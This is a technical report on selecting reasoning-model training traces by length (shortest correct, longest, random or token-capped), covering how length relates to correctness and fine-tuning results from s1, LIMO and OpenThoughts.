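# Choosing Reasoning Traces by Length: Shortest, Longest, Random or Capped Samples in Training Data

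## What is selection by trace length?

Selection by trace length means choosing a reasoning model's training examples by the length of their reasoning traces. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, and that written working is the reasoning trace, or trace. The trace ends with a special marker, the end-of-thinking token, which is followed by the answer meant for the user. Length is measured in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

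Developers often train such models to imitate a teacher model. The teacher writes traces and answers, and the student model learns to predict them token by token. Training on given responses in this way is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The teacher is usually the stronger model, though a model can also be its own teacher. Because a teacher chooses its words partly at random, it writes a different trace each time it is given the same question, and one trace may be several times as long as another. Developers then have to choose which traces to use for training. Length is the easiest criterion to apply, because counting tokens requires neither a second model nor a human reader.

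### From question to training example

A typical pipeline starts with questions that have a checkable answer, such as competition math problems. The curator sends each question to the teacher several times. A checker compares each response's final answer with a reference answer or, for programming tasks, runs the code against tests. The curator discards the responses that fail and pairs each of the rest with its question to make an SFT example.

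This draw-and-check procedure is usually called rejection sampling. *Concise-9B* (2026), a study of shortening traces by self-training, groups STaR, RFT, RAFT and ReST-EM under this name. In all of these except RFT, the model trains on the traces that pass, answers the questions again, and repeats the cycle. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the term differently in *s1*, where it means sampling from an already trained model until a response fits under a token limit, whether or not the answer is right. In this report, it always means keeping traces that pass a quality check, normally a correct final answer.

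The check is coarse. It passes traces that make a mistake and recover, and traces that reach the right number through bad reasoning. If the teacher never answers a question correctly, the question drops out, whatever length rule the curator applies afterwards.

### Four rules, eight samples

Write $r_1, \dots, r_n$ for the teacher's responses to one question, $|r_i|$ for the length of the trace in response $i$, and $C$ for the set of responses whose final answer is correct. Four rules cover most of what curators do:

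- **Shortest correct:** keep the response in $C$ with the smallest $|r_i|$.
- **Longest:** keep the response in $C$ with the largest $|r_i|$.
- **Random:** draw one response from $C$, each with equal probability.
- **Token cap:** fix a limit $L$ and keep every response in $C$ with $|r_i| \le L$.

Suppose the teacher answers a question eight times. The five correct traces are 3,000, 3,800, 5,200, 9,000 and 14,000 tokens long, and the three wrong ones are 2,100, 6,500 and 21,000. The table shows which traces each rule keeps and, for comparison, includes two variants that don't check whether the answer is correct.

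| Rule | Traces kept (tokens) | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest correct | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Longest correct | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Random correct | any one of the five correct traces | 7,000 (expected) |
| Cap at 8,000, correct only | 3,000; 3,800; 5,200 | 4,000 |
| Shorter half, no check | 2,100; 3,000; 3,800; 5,200 | 3,525 |
| Longer half, no check | 6,500; 9,000; 14,000; 21,000 | 12,625 |

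The shortest sample in this example is wrong, so the rule specifies the shortest correct sample. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranks samples from shortest to longest, starting at zero, so the shortest correct one here has rank 1. If answers aren't checked, a length rule also changes how many errors the student copies, because shorter samples of a question tend to be right more often. In the example, one in four traces is wrong in the shorter half and two in four in the longer half.

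Random choice is the natural baseline because it preserves the teacher's usual mix of trace lengths. Over a thousand questions like this one, the student would train on about 7 million tokens of trace under random choice, 3 million under the shortest-correct rule and 14 million under the longest rule. Two training sets with the same number of examples can therefore differ almost fivefold in the amount of text, so comparing rules at equal example counts does not hold training compute equal.

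The number of samples also matters. Drawing 64 responses instead of eight tends to make the shortest correct one shorter and the longest one longer, but it doesn't change the expected length of a random one. Selecting the shortest correct response therefore has a small effect on length with two samples and a large effect with many.

There are three ways to enforce a token cap, so the method needs to be specified. The curator can let the teacher finish and then drop traces that are too long, as in the table. The curator can also truncate long traces at the limit and train on what remains. The 14,000-token trace would then lose its last 6,000 tokens, including its conclusion and end-of-thinking token. The third option is to stop the teacher at the limit. This saves money in the example, because the teacher generates 44,600 tokens for the eight traces instead of 64,600 if it stops at 8,000 tokens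 per trace. The three halted traces fail the check because they have no final answer, leaving the same three correct traces as with the first method.

A cap can also remove whole questions. With a limit of 2,500 tokens, the example question has no correct traces left, so it drops out of the training set. Hard questions are the most likely to be removed, because their correct traces are mostly long.

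### Length as weight

Length does more than change what the student reads. Depending on a detail of the training code, it also changes how much each example counts. The SFT loss for example $i$, with question $q_i$ and a response of $T_i$ tokens $y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,T_i}$, is

$$\ell_i = -\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t} \mid q_i,\, y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,t-1}\right)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the next token. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss small, that is, to make the teacher's tokens probable. With $N$ examples there are two common ways to combine the losses:

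$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i}{\sum_i T_i} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{example}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{\ell_i}{T_i}$$

The token average gives every token the same weight, so an example counts in proportion to its length. If a batch contains only the 3,000-token and 14,000-token traces from above, and we ignore their short visible answers, the long trace gets 82% of the weight (14,000 of 17,000 tokens), almost five times as much as the short one. The example average gives each trace half the weight, so each token in the short trace counts almost five times as much as each token in the long one.

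With one trace per question, a token average gives more weight to questions with long traces. The longest rule can increase this imbalance because it keeps more tokens for questions where the teacher's traces are wordy. Training code normally takes the average within a batch, the handful of examples it processes before each update. If a batch holds one example, the two formulas give the same result.

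The student learns how long to reason through the end-of-thinking token, because the loss has no explicit term for length. At each position in a trace, the training text either continues or stops, and the student learns how probable stopping is at that point. A 14,000-token trace contains thousands of examples of continuing and one of stopping.

### One question or many

The selection described so far is same-question selection, in which the curator chooses among several traces that answer one question. In across-question selection, the curator starts with a pool of questions, often with a single trace each, ranks the question-trace pairs by trace length, and keeps, say, the thousand longest. The index $j$ in $|r_j|$ then refers to questions instead of samples, and the selection changes which questions are in the training data.

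Trace length reflects different things depending on whether the traces answer the same question or different ones. Among samples of one question, the difficulty is constant, so a longer trace reflects the route the teacher happened to take, such as a false start, a second method or a round of rechecking. Across questions, length mostly reflects what the question requires, so a curator who keeps the longest traces of a mixed pool will collect hard problems and lose easy ones. Chance still matters when each question has only one trace. If the teacher had answered the example question just once, it might have produced 3,000 tokens or 14,000, and the question's rank would have changed accordingly.

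### Where the rules came from

The rule of choosing the longest examples began as across-question selection, in work on chat models that wrote no reasoning traces. Two papers proposed it in February 2024. Both fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 on the examples with the longest responses in existing instruction datasets, including Alpaca (52,000 instruction-response pairs written by an OpenAI model). In *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shen (2024) ranked the pairs by the token length of their responses and kept the longest. With GPT-4 as judge, a model trained on only the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses won 68% of comparisons with a model trained on all 52,000 and lost 20%. A model trained on the 1,000 shortest scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 means parity with the full set and 0 means losing every comparison.

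*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses with one trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that people had selected and partly written by hand. The long-response model won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3%. A judge's preference for length does not seem to explain the advantage, because the two models wrote responses of similar length. Human evaluators who were told to disregard length also preferred the long-response model to one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 judgments. Selecting the longest responses worked less well on WizardLM, a collection of 70,000 more elaborate instructions. There, Shen's model trained on the 1,000 longest lost to one trained on the full set, and Shen needed the 4,200 longest to beat it.

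The two papers justify the rule differently. Zhao and colleagues argue that long responses carry more information and are harder to memorise, so the model has to learn the manner of a good response. Shen argues that SFT teaches style more than knowledge and that people find detailed responses more helpful. Neither argument concerns correctness, and neither pipeline had an answer checker, since an instruction to write a story has no reference answer. Selecting by length also skewed the sample towards creative writing. Shen found that "write", "generate", "create" and "compose" were the main verbs in 70% of the instructions behind Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses.

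The shortest-correct rule, by contrast, arose with reasoning models, as a way to select among responses to the same question. It was meant to reduce overthinking, which *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey of efficient reasoning, defines as a tendency toward needlessly long, redundant or convoluted reasoning that uses extra time and compute and can even lower accuracy. The survey's example is a model that produces a full chain of reasoning for "What is 2 + 3?" The idea was that if a model sometimes solves a problem briefly, it could train on those brief solutions. According to *Concise-9B*, the team behind the Kimi models fine-tuned on the shortest correct of eight responses per question, and Munkhbat and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained models on short correct samples of their own.

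As originally used, "keep the longest" and "keep the shortest correct" select different things. The longest rule was used to choose questions for training a chat model, in the hope of better responses, while the shortest-correct rule was used to choose among answers to a fixed question, in the hope of answers that take less compute. Comparing their successes can easily mean comparing a change of questions with a change of traces.

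### Three projects that recur below

Much of the evidence comes from three open projects of 2025, and each uses length in its own way.

*s1* reduces a pool of about 59,000 questions, each with a single trace from Google's Gemini, to 1,000 examples. With one trace per question, it uses length only to choose between questions. Muennighoff and colleagues treat a long trace as a sign of a hard problem and favour such problems in the final draw. They also build two comparison sets, one of 1,000 random examples and one of the 1,000 longest. They do not require correct answers, and their grader judged only 53.6% of the final set correct. They accept this because they want the student to learn the reasoning process.

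In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) use length to help select both solutions and problems. They collect several solutions to each mathematics problem from three teacher models, score them by a formula in which length counts for 30%, and keep the best-scoring solution. They then rank the problems by those same scores and train on the top 800. Greater length therefore raises both a solution's chance of being kept and its problem's chance of being selected.

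OpenThoughts is a much larger effort, with a final dataset of 1.2 million examples in mathematics, code and science. In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) draw 16 teacher answers per question and test several filters, including keeping the 8 shortest or the 8 longest without checking correctness. The final dataset does not filter answers, although an earlier release dropped wrong ones. Separately, the team selects mathematics and science questions by having a small OpenAI model answer each one and keeping the questions with the longest responses. This is selection across questions, and the student does not train on the measured responses because the teacher writes the training traces afterwards.

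## How are length and correctness related?

Reasoning models write longer traces for harder questions, and they score higher when they are allowed to reason for longer. Yet when a model answers the same question many times, its shorter traces are correct more often than its longer ones. These findings are compatible because difficulty lengthens all of a question's traces, and the longest of those traces are disproportionately wrong.

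### Twenty answers to one question

The clearest comparison of traces of different lengths for the same question comes from Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, a different work from the survey with a similar title. Before fine-tuning any student, they sampled 20 answers per question from four open reasoning models and calculated how each model would score if it always submitted the answer with the shortest, the longest or a randomly chosen trace. The models were DeepSeek-R1, a 670-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek; R1-Distill-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's traces by SFT; QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team; and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 49B. The 90 mathematics problems came from three high-school competitions, with 30 each from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2025.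 The table gives accuracy on these problems, with mean trace length in tokens in brackets.

| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B | 60.0% (5,791) | 55.5% (11,218) | 37.8% (19,233) |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% (7,083) | 47.7% (12,270) | 28.9% (19,098) |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% (10,109) | 68.9% (14,685) | 56.7% (21,867) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.3% (12,750) | 78.2% (18,954) | 58.9% (24,615) |

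The evidence that the longest sample is less accurate than a random one is stronger than the evidence that the shortest is more accurate. Hassid and colleagues also tested the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, bringing the total to 16 pairs of model and benchmark. The longest sample did worse than a random one in all 16. The shortest did better in 12 and worse in the other four, where the largest drop was 5.6 points, for QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. With one answer per problem, QwQ-32B's overall gain of 2.2 points amounts to two problems out of 90. Some smaller models gained more. R1-Distill-7B, for example, scored 57.8% with its shortest samples, 41.7% with random ones and 22.2% with its longest.

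The comparison excludes samples that reached the 32,768-token limit without finishing, many of which were stuck in endless loops. Including them would have made the longest samples look even worse, since an unfinished trace has no answer. The result therefore applies only to traces that finished on their own, and some of the excluded traces might have succeeded under a higher limit.

Hassid and colleagues used the pattern to design a method that starts several traces in parallel, stops the rest once the first few have finished, and takes a vote among those few. Voting among the first three to finish beat majority voting over all the traces at every compute budget and cut waiting time by up to 33%. Using only the first trace to finish worked well with few samples, but with more samples, majority voting over all the traces did better on three of the four models.

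### Harder questions still take longer

To examine the role of difficulty, Hassid and colleagues split the mathematics problems into thirds by each model's success rate. The table shows the mean trace lengths for R1-Distill-32B.

| Problems | Correct traces | Wrong traces | All traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest third | 4,900 | 13,700 | 5,300 |
| Middle third | 10,900 | 17,300 | 13,300 |
| Hardest third | 14,400 | 15,800 | 15,700 |

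Correct traces are shorter than wrong ones in every row, and the overall trace length increases from row to row. A correct trace on a hard problem is on average longer than a wrong trace on an easy one, so no single length threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones across questions. The other three models show the same pattern in mathematics. This pattern also supports the assumption behind the question selection in *s1* that harder problems need more thinking tokens. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) also reports that wrong answers have longer traces on AIME and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and that response length on MATH500 rises with difficulty.

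The average lengths of correct and wrong responses across a benchmark partly reflect problem difficulty, because hard problems produce both more errors and longer traces. In an appendix to their work on OpenThoughts, Guha and colleagues report that R1-Distill-7B's correct responses on AIME 2024 averaged 7,817 tokens and its wrong ones 18,198. They also compared the shortest and longest responses to each problem, which controls for difficulty. On AIME 2024, R1-Distill-7B scored 66.7% with its shortest responses, 36.7% with its longest and 55.0% on average. A majority vote scored 76.7%. The shortest response also beat the longest for the other three models they tested, though for Sky-T1-32B, whose traces are brief, the margin was a single problem.

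The results on GPQA Diamond are weaker. The shortest response scored 7, 5 and 1 points higher than the longest for three models and 1.5 points lower for Sky-T1-32B. For that model and for s1-32B, the shortest and longest responses both scored below the average response, which would fit accuracy peaking at a middle length. The majority votes in the same comparison look unreliable, because they score between 25% and 30%, close to guessing among four options and far below the models' averages. In Hassid and colleagues' data, the link between shorter traces and correctness disappears on the hardest third of GPQA Diamond, where correct traces are as long as wrong ones or slightly longer.

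*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested how well length predicts correctness in eight open models on five benchmarks. It used AUROC, the chance that ranking by length places a randomly drawn correct answer above a randomly drawn wrong one, where 0.5 means no relation. Devic and colleagues had earlier found values of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, and attributed the difference to reasoning training. Althoubi reproduced their multiple-choice results. On open-ended mathematics, however, length predicted correctness equally well whether Qwen3's reasoning mode was on or off, and the highest value in the study, 0.965, came from a model with no reasoning training. The answer format may explain why the results differ, since a multiple-choice trace that goes wrong can still end on the right letter one time in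 four.

A signal can have a high AUROC because it separates easy questions from hard ones, so a high AUROC does not guarantee that length helps to choose among samples for one question. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence signals, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

### Choosing a long trace and lengthening a trace

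Muennighoff and colleagues found the same-question pattern with a different method. They sampled from s1-32B on AIME 2024 until every trace fitted under a token limit, using limits from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy tended to fall as the limit rose, and the highest score was 40%. They needed an average of 655 tries per sample at the 3,500-token limit and 97 at 4,000. Raising the limit only adds longer traces, so the falling accuracy implies that those traces were wrong more often.

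Yet forcing the same model to keep thinking raised its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%. Each time the model was about to end its trace, they suppressed the end-of-thinking token and appended "Wait". Guha and colleagues saw a larger gain with Anthropic's Claude 3.7, whose AIME 2024 score rose from 18.0% without thinking to 51.3% with a thinking budget of about 63,000 tokens.

These experiments change how much a model may think, whereas picking the longest of 20 samples only selects among attempts the model has already made. Many of the longest attempts ran long because they were going badly. A larger budget can therefore help even though the longest samples have a poor record, and that benefit is no reason to choose the longest sample.

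### Where the relation weakens

The strength of the relation varies between models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sampled three responses from each model for each of 150 MATH500 problems. Each model's 450 responses were then sorted by length and divided into ten equal groups. The table gives the accuracy of the shortest group, the most accurate group and the two longest groups.

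| Model | Shortest tenth | Most accurate tenth | Second-longest tenth | Longest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% | 62.2% | 44.4% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% | 51.1% | 24.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100.0% | 68.9% | 84.4% |

Accuracy drops sharply in the groups with the longest traces for DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled model. Zhai and colleagues describe the relation as weak for QwQ and essentially flat for Qwen3, but Qwen3's accuracy falls by 31 points before it recovers. They suggest that R1 produces unusually long traces when it has difficulty with a problem, while QwQ and Qwen3 routinely produce long traces full of rechecking that does little harm.

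This contrast calls for caution for two reasons. First, the groups pool different problems, so the longest groups also contain the hardest problems. Zhai and colleagues plotted the five difficulty levels separately and still found the clearest decline for R1 and its distilled model, but with only about nine responses per point. Second, the study had a limit of 8,192 tokens. The longest tenth of responses averaged about 4,500 words for R1 and 4,700 for the distilled model. In mathematical text, that may be close to 8,192 tokens, so some traces may have hit the limit before reaching an answer. Qwen3's longest tenth averaged 8,898 words, which should be impossible under the same limit, since a word takes at least one token. If the limit cut off only the two DeepSeek models, it would explain part of their collapse.

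QwQ's longest samples also did worse than its random ones on harder material, scoring 12 points lower on the competition problems in Hassid and colleagues' comparison.

Difficulty helps to explain why results differ between benchmarks. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sampled repeatedly from three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on MATH500 and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. To compare traces across questions, they rescaled the lengths within each question:

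$$z = \frac{|r| - \mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

Here $|r|$ is the length of a trace, and $\mu_q$ and $\sigma_q$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct traces for question $q$. On questions that a model answered correctly more than 75% of the time, accuracy stayed high at almost every length and dipped slightly for very long traces. On questions with a success rate of 25% or less, accuracy was low at every length. Length mattered mainly for the questions in between, where accuracy peaked at or just below the average length of a correct trace and fell for shorter and longer traces.

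This pattern is partly due to the method. When a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, length can make little difference to its accuracy. The scale also uses the mean and spread of the correct traces, which keeps those traces near zero. If a question has only two correct traces, both lie exactly one standard deviation from their mean, while wrong traces can fall anywhere. The drop in accuracy among short traces still supports checking answers first, since a very short trace may come from a model that gave up early or guessed.

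### Wrong starts

To explain the errors in long samples, Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model tends to be on the right track from the start in short samples, while in long ones it makes mistakes, questions earlier steps and backtracks. Their evidence is one AIME problem about segments of length 1 whose ends lie on two axes. In the short sample, the model identified the curve that bounds the segments and correctly answered 23. In the longer one, it treated the curve as a circle, found no valid point, noted that something was wrong and tried several other approaches. It answered 5 after 5,923 tokens of thinking.

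Hassid and colleagues looked for the same behaviour on a larger scale by counting words and phrases such as "wait", "but", "alternatively" and "hmm". On the mathematics benchmarks, R1-Distill-32B averaged 95 of these in its correct traces and 352 in its wrong ones. A long trace contains more of every common word, so they also compared traces of similar length. Between 5,000 and 10,000 tokens, the averages were 88 for correct traces and 166 for wrong ones. Wrong traces also contained more of these words in most other comparisons. The main exception was DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics, where correct traces contained more of them in six of the seven length bands.

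The counts are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. A "but" can introduce an ordinary step, and traces of equal length may come from problems of unequal difficulty. Showing that wrong starts cause long traces would require locating the first error in each trace and measuring how much the model wrote after it.

### Among correct traces

Most curators of reasoning data check answers before they apply a length rule, and this check lowers the average trace length. In the middle third of problems above, R1-Distill-32B's traces averaged 13,300 tokens, but its correct ones averaged 10,900, or 18% less. Part of this difference arises because the easier problems in the group supply more of the correct traces. Once the wrong answers are removed, length can no longer indicate whether a final answer is right, but it may still indicate how much a model wrote after it had done enough to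 answer.

Zhai and colleagues measured how much of a correct trace comes after the model can already give the right answer. They cut each trace after successive steps, forced the model to answer at each cut, and recorded the earliest cut that gave the right answer. On average, 61% to 93% of a trace's steps came after that point, depending on the model and the benchmark. When GPT-4o-mini answered from the same partial traces instead, the share was 31% to 60%. In one of R1's traces, the first of 86 steps was enough, while a base-conversion problem needed all 45 steps. The measure probably overstates the waste, because a model that answers correctly after one step may have needed little reasoning for that question. Still, the results suggest that a short correct trace can be as complete as a long one, with less rechecking at the end.

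The shortest-correct rule does not shorten all questions equally. Easy questions have more correct samples to choose from, so their shortest one tends to lie further below the average. A simple calculation illustrates this, though real trace lengths will not follow it exactly. Suppose the lengths of a question's $n$ correct traces are independent and spread evenly between $a$ and $b$. The probability that all of them exceed a length $x$ is $\left(\frac{b-x}{b-a}\right)^n$, so the expected length of the shortest is

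$$E[\min] = a + \int_a^b \left(\frac{b-x}{b-a}\right)^n dx = a + \frac{b-a}{n+1}$$

On average, the shortest of 14 correct traces therefore lies 1/15, or 7%, of the way up the range of lengths. The shortest of two lies 33% of the way up, and a random trace 50%. The table applies this to two questions with 16 samples each. The easy question has 14 correct traces, between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens long, and the hard one has two, between 8,000 and 24,000 tokens long.

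| Rule | Easy question (tokens) | Hard question (tokens) | Hard relative to easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest correct | 2,533 | 13,333 | 5.3 times |
| Random correct | 6,000 | 16,000 | 2.7 times |
| Longest correct | 9,467 | 18,667 | 2.0 times |

Compared with random choice, the shortest-correct rule shortens the easy question's trace by 58% and the hard question's by 17%. In the resulting training data, length rises more steeply with difficulty than it does in the teacher's own output. The hard question's share of the trace tokens also grows from 73% to 84%, which gives it more weight when training averages over tokens. The longest rule makes length rise less steeply and reduces the hard question's share.

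Measured savings are smaller than in this example. For DeepSeek-R1 on MATH500, Zhai and colleagues found that the shortest of two correct traces was 11.8% shorter than a random one, and the shortest of three was 16.3% shorter. Given the result for two, evenly spaced lengths would make the shortest of three 17.7% shorter, so the formula is roughly right over that small step. But the measured lengths cover a narrower range than those in the table, and with that range, choosing the shortest of 14 correct traces would save about 31% instead of 58%. If the teacher solves a question only once, the shortest, longest and random rules all keep the same trace.

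## Should one keep the shortest, the longest or a random teacher trace?

Keeping the shortest trace is the best default if the student's running costs matter, because students trained on short traces write somewhat less, with no clear loss of accuracy. The choice does little to raise accuracy. In the two comparisons closest to this question, most differences between the rules are a point or two, in both directions, and chance could explain most of them. Neither comparison checked answers before applying the length rule, so neither tests keeping the shortest correct trace.

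### Ten traces for each s1 question

Hassid and colleagues followed their study of repeated sampling with a training experiment. They had QwQ-32B answer each of the 1,000 questions in the s1 dataset ten times. They built three training sets from the responses, keeping for each question the one with the shortest trace (S1-short), the longest (S1-long) or a random one (S1-random). They fine-tuned two ordinary chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on each set. They were not sure that short traces would help, since these might discourage a student model from the backtracking it needs to reach a solution.

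Each student answered every test question 20 times. The table gives accuracy, with mean trace length in tokens in brackets.

| Student and benchmark | S1-short | S1-random | S1-long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 68.3% (15,364) | 68.8% (16,145) | 67.3% (16,912) |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 60.2% (17,195) | 59.3% (17,798) | 58.5% (17,973) |
| 32B, HMMT | 45.2% (17,557) | 40.8% (19,243) | 42.1% (19,397) |
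| 32B, GPQA Diamond | 64.8% (10,845) | 62.5% (11,566) | 63.7% (12,279) |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 22.0% (24,495) | 22.0% (25,207) | 21.7% (26,210) |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 20.8% (21,945) | 22.0% (23,822) | 19.5% (24,395) |
| 7B, HMMT | 11.2% (23,329) | 10.8% (25,028) | 9.2% (26,153) |
| 7B, GPQA Diamond | 40.3% (13,093) | 39.1% (14,095) | 38.5% (15,528) |

S1-short beat S1-long in all eight rows, even though S1-long's longer traces provided more training text. Against S1-random, S1-short won five rows, lost two and tied one. Averaged over the three mathematics competitions, the 32B student scored 57.9% with S1-short, 56.3% with S1-random and 56.0% with S1-long. Most of the 1.6-point gain over S1-random came from HMMT. The 7B student did no better with S1-short (18.0%) than with S1-random (18.2%), and scored 16.8% with S1-long.

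Hassid and colleagues give no error bars, but the number of answers puts a limit on the sampling error. A competition with 30 problems yields 600 answers per student, and a single right-or-wrong answer has a variance of at most 0.25. The standard error of the difference between two students is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{600} + \frac{0.25}{600}} \approx 0.029$$

or 2.9 points. For the three competitions together the limit is 1.7 points, and for GPQA Diamond it is 1.1. The true errors are probably smaller, because a student gets many problems nearly always right or nearly always wrong. By this measure the 32B student's 2.3-point gain on GPQA Diamond is at least two standard errors, and its 1.6-point gain in mathematics could be as little as one. The calculation leaves out a second source of chance. Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data gives two slightly different students,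 and the experiment has no repeated training runs to show how different.

The effect on output length is more consistent. Students trained on S1-short wrote the shortest traces in every row, and in mathematics both wrote 5.8% less than with S1-random. They seem to have reproduced about a fifth of the reduction in their training traces. On competition problems, QwQ-32B's shortest trace out of 20 was 31% shorter than a random one, and if lengths are evenly spread, the shortest of ten would be about 28% shorter. The s1 questions are more varied than competition problems, so this is only a rough guide.

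The 32,768-token generation limit may have hidden part of the effect in the 7B student. When trained on S1-random, the student averaged 24,686 tokens on the mathematics problems, compared with 14,685 for QwQ-32B itself. With averages so close to the limit, many of the student's traces probably reached it, and a limit shortens the longest traces most.

### Eight of sixteen in OpenThoughts

The OpenThoughts experiment used more data and a less strict length filter. Guha and colleagues ran it separately for code, mathematics and science. In each subject, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 16 responses to each question, 63,200 in total, and a filter reduced them to 31,600 training examples. The length filters kept the 8 shortest or the 8 longest responses to each question, so every question stayed in the data. The student model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

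Guha and colleagues scored each student by its average on eight benchmarks. Three covered mathematics (AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023, a 40-problem school competition) and three covered programming (CodeElo, CodeForces and LiveCodeBench). The other two were GPQA Diamond and JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The table shows these averages with their standard errors. It includes two filters meant to select correct responses and a baseline trained on all 63,200 responses.

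| Responses kept | Code data | Mathematics data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest 8 of 16 | 42.0 ± 0.5 | 41.1 ± 0.4 | 36.2 ± 0.5 |
| Longest 8 of 16 | 41.0 ± 0.4 | 40.5 ± 0.5 | 37.5 ± 0.3 |
| Random half | 39.8 ± 0.4 | 41.6 ± 0.4 | 36.5 ± 0.4 |
| Judged correct by GPT-4o-mini | 40.7 ± 0.4 | 40.0 ± 0.5 | 35.6 ± 0.5 |
| In agreement with the majority | 41.3 ± 0.5 | 41.0 ± 0.4 | 35.7 ± 0.5 |
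| All (twice as many examples) | 42.2 ± 0.5 | 41.9 ± 0.4 | 38.3 ± 0.4 |

Keeping the shortest responses works best for code, random ones for mathematics and the longest for science. Random choice comes second for science and last for code. This suggests that accuracy does not rise or fall steadily with trace length for code or mathematics, because random choice gives traces of intermediate length and would otherwise come second there too.

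The standard errors come from repeating the evaluation, so they don't cover differences between training runs. An earlier stage of the same project gives an idea of how large those differences can be. Guha and colleagues trained a student on 31,600 unfiltered examples with 16 responses per question. The random half used nearly the same recipe but spread its examples over about twice as many questions. The earlier student scored 41.3 for code and 40.1 for mathematics, while the random half scored 39.8 and 41.6. Nearly the same recipe can thus produce scores that differ by 1.5 points in either direction. Of the six gaps between a length filter and the random half, only the 2.2-point advantage of the shortest responses for code is larger.

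Breaking the averages down by benchmark subject shows where that advantage comes from.

| Training data | Benchmarks | Shortest 8 | Random half | Longest 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 26.5 | 25.1 | 26.9 |
| Code | Mathematics | 54.4 | 52.2 | 55.4 |
| Code | Science | 46.9 | 43.0 | 40.5 |
| Mathematics | Code | 14.8 | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.7 | 64.8 | 63.9 |
| Mathematics | Science | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
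| Science | Code | 11.4 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| Science | Mathematics | 53.6 | 53.9 | 55.4 |
| Science | Science | 47.5 | 48.8 | 48.8 |

With code data, the longest responses did slightly better than the shortest on code and mathematics but much worse on science. Almost all of the science gap comes from GPQA Diamond, where the student trained on short responses scored 47.3 and the one trained on long responses scored 36.7. (An appendix attributes the higher score to the longest responses, but the numbers match the results for the shortest.) Without GPQA Diamond, the longest responses would lead by 41.6 to 41.3. The science advantage also disappeared once Guha and colleagues added science data to the mix, with both versions scoring 52.7 on GPQA Diamond. Science scores therefore give a curator building a mixed dataset little reason to prefer short code traces.

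When the benchmarks match the subject of the training data, training on the longest responses beats training on the shortest by 0.4 points for code, 0.2 for mathematics and 1.3 for science. The code and mathematics leads are smaller than their standard errors. The science lead is about one and a half times its standard error of 0.8 points, which is suggestive but could still be due to chance. On the s1 questions, by contrast, the shortest traces beat the longest throughout.

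The filtering results include accuracy but not output length, so they cannot show whether training on the shorter half reduced the compute needed to run the student. Reducing that compute is the main reason to prefer short traces.

### Why OpenThoughts kept every answer

Training on all the responses did about as well as the best filter for code and better than every filter for mathematics and science. The best filter for code, a simple text classifier favouring responses that resembled R1's rather than GPT-4o-mini's, scored 42.3, against 42.2 for the unfiltered data. The best for mathematics was random choice, which scored 41.6 against 41.9, and the best for science was keeping the longest responses, which scored 37.5 against 38.3. Guha and colleagues concluded that no filter improved results enough to justify discarding half the data, and they left filtering out of the final pipeline.

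This argument is about the cost of generating the teacher's responses. If R1 writes 16 responses to a question and eight are discarded, each remaining training example costs twice as much to generate. For a curator with plenty of responses but limited computing power for training, the relevant comparison is between sets of equal size.

The unfiltered baseline may also have been trained with a different batch size and learning rate from the filtered sets. The project normally trained sets of up to 31,600 examples in batches of 128, and larger sets in batches of 512 with twice the learning rate, both for five passes over the data. If it did so here, the unfiltered student was trained on twice as many examples but received only about 620 updates, compared with about 1,230 for the others. The comparison would then not isolate the value of the extra responses.

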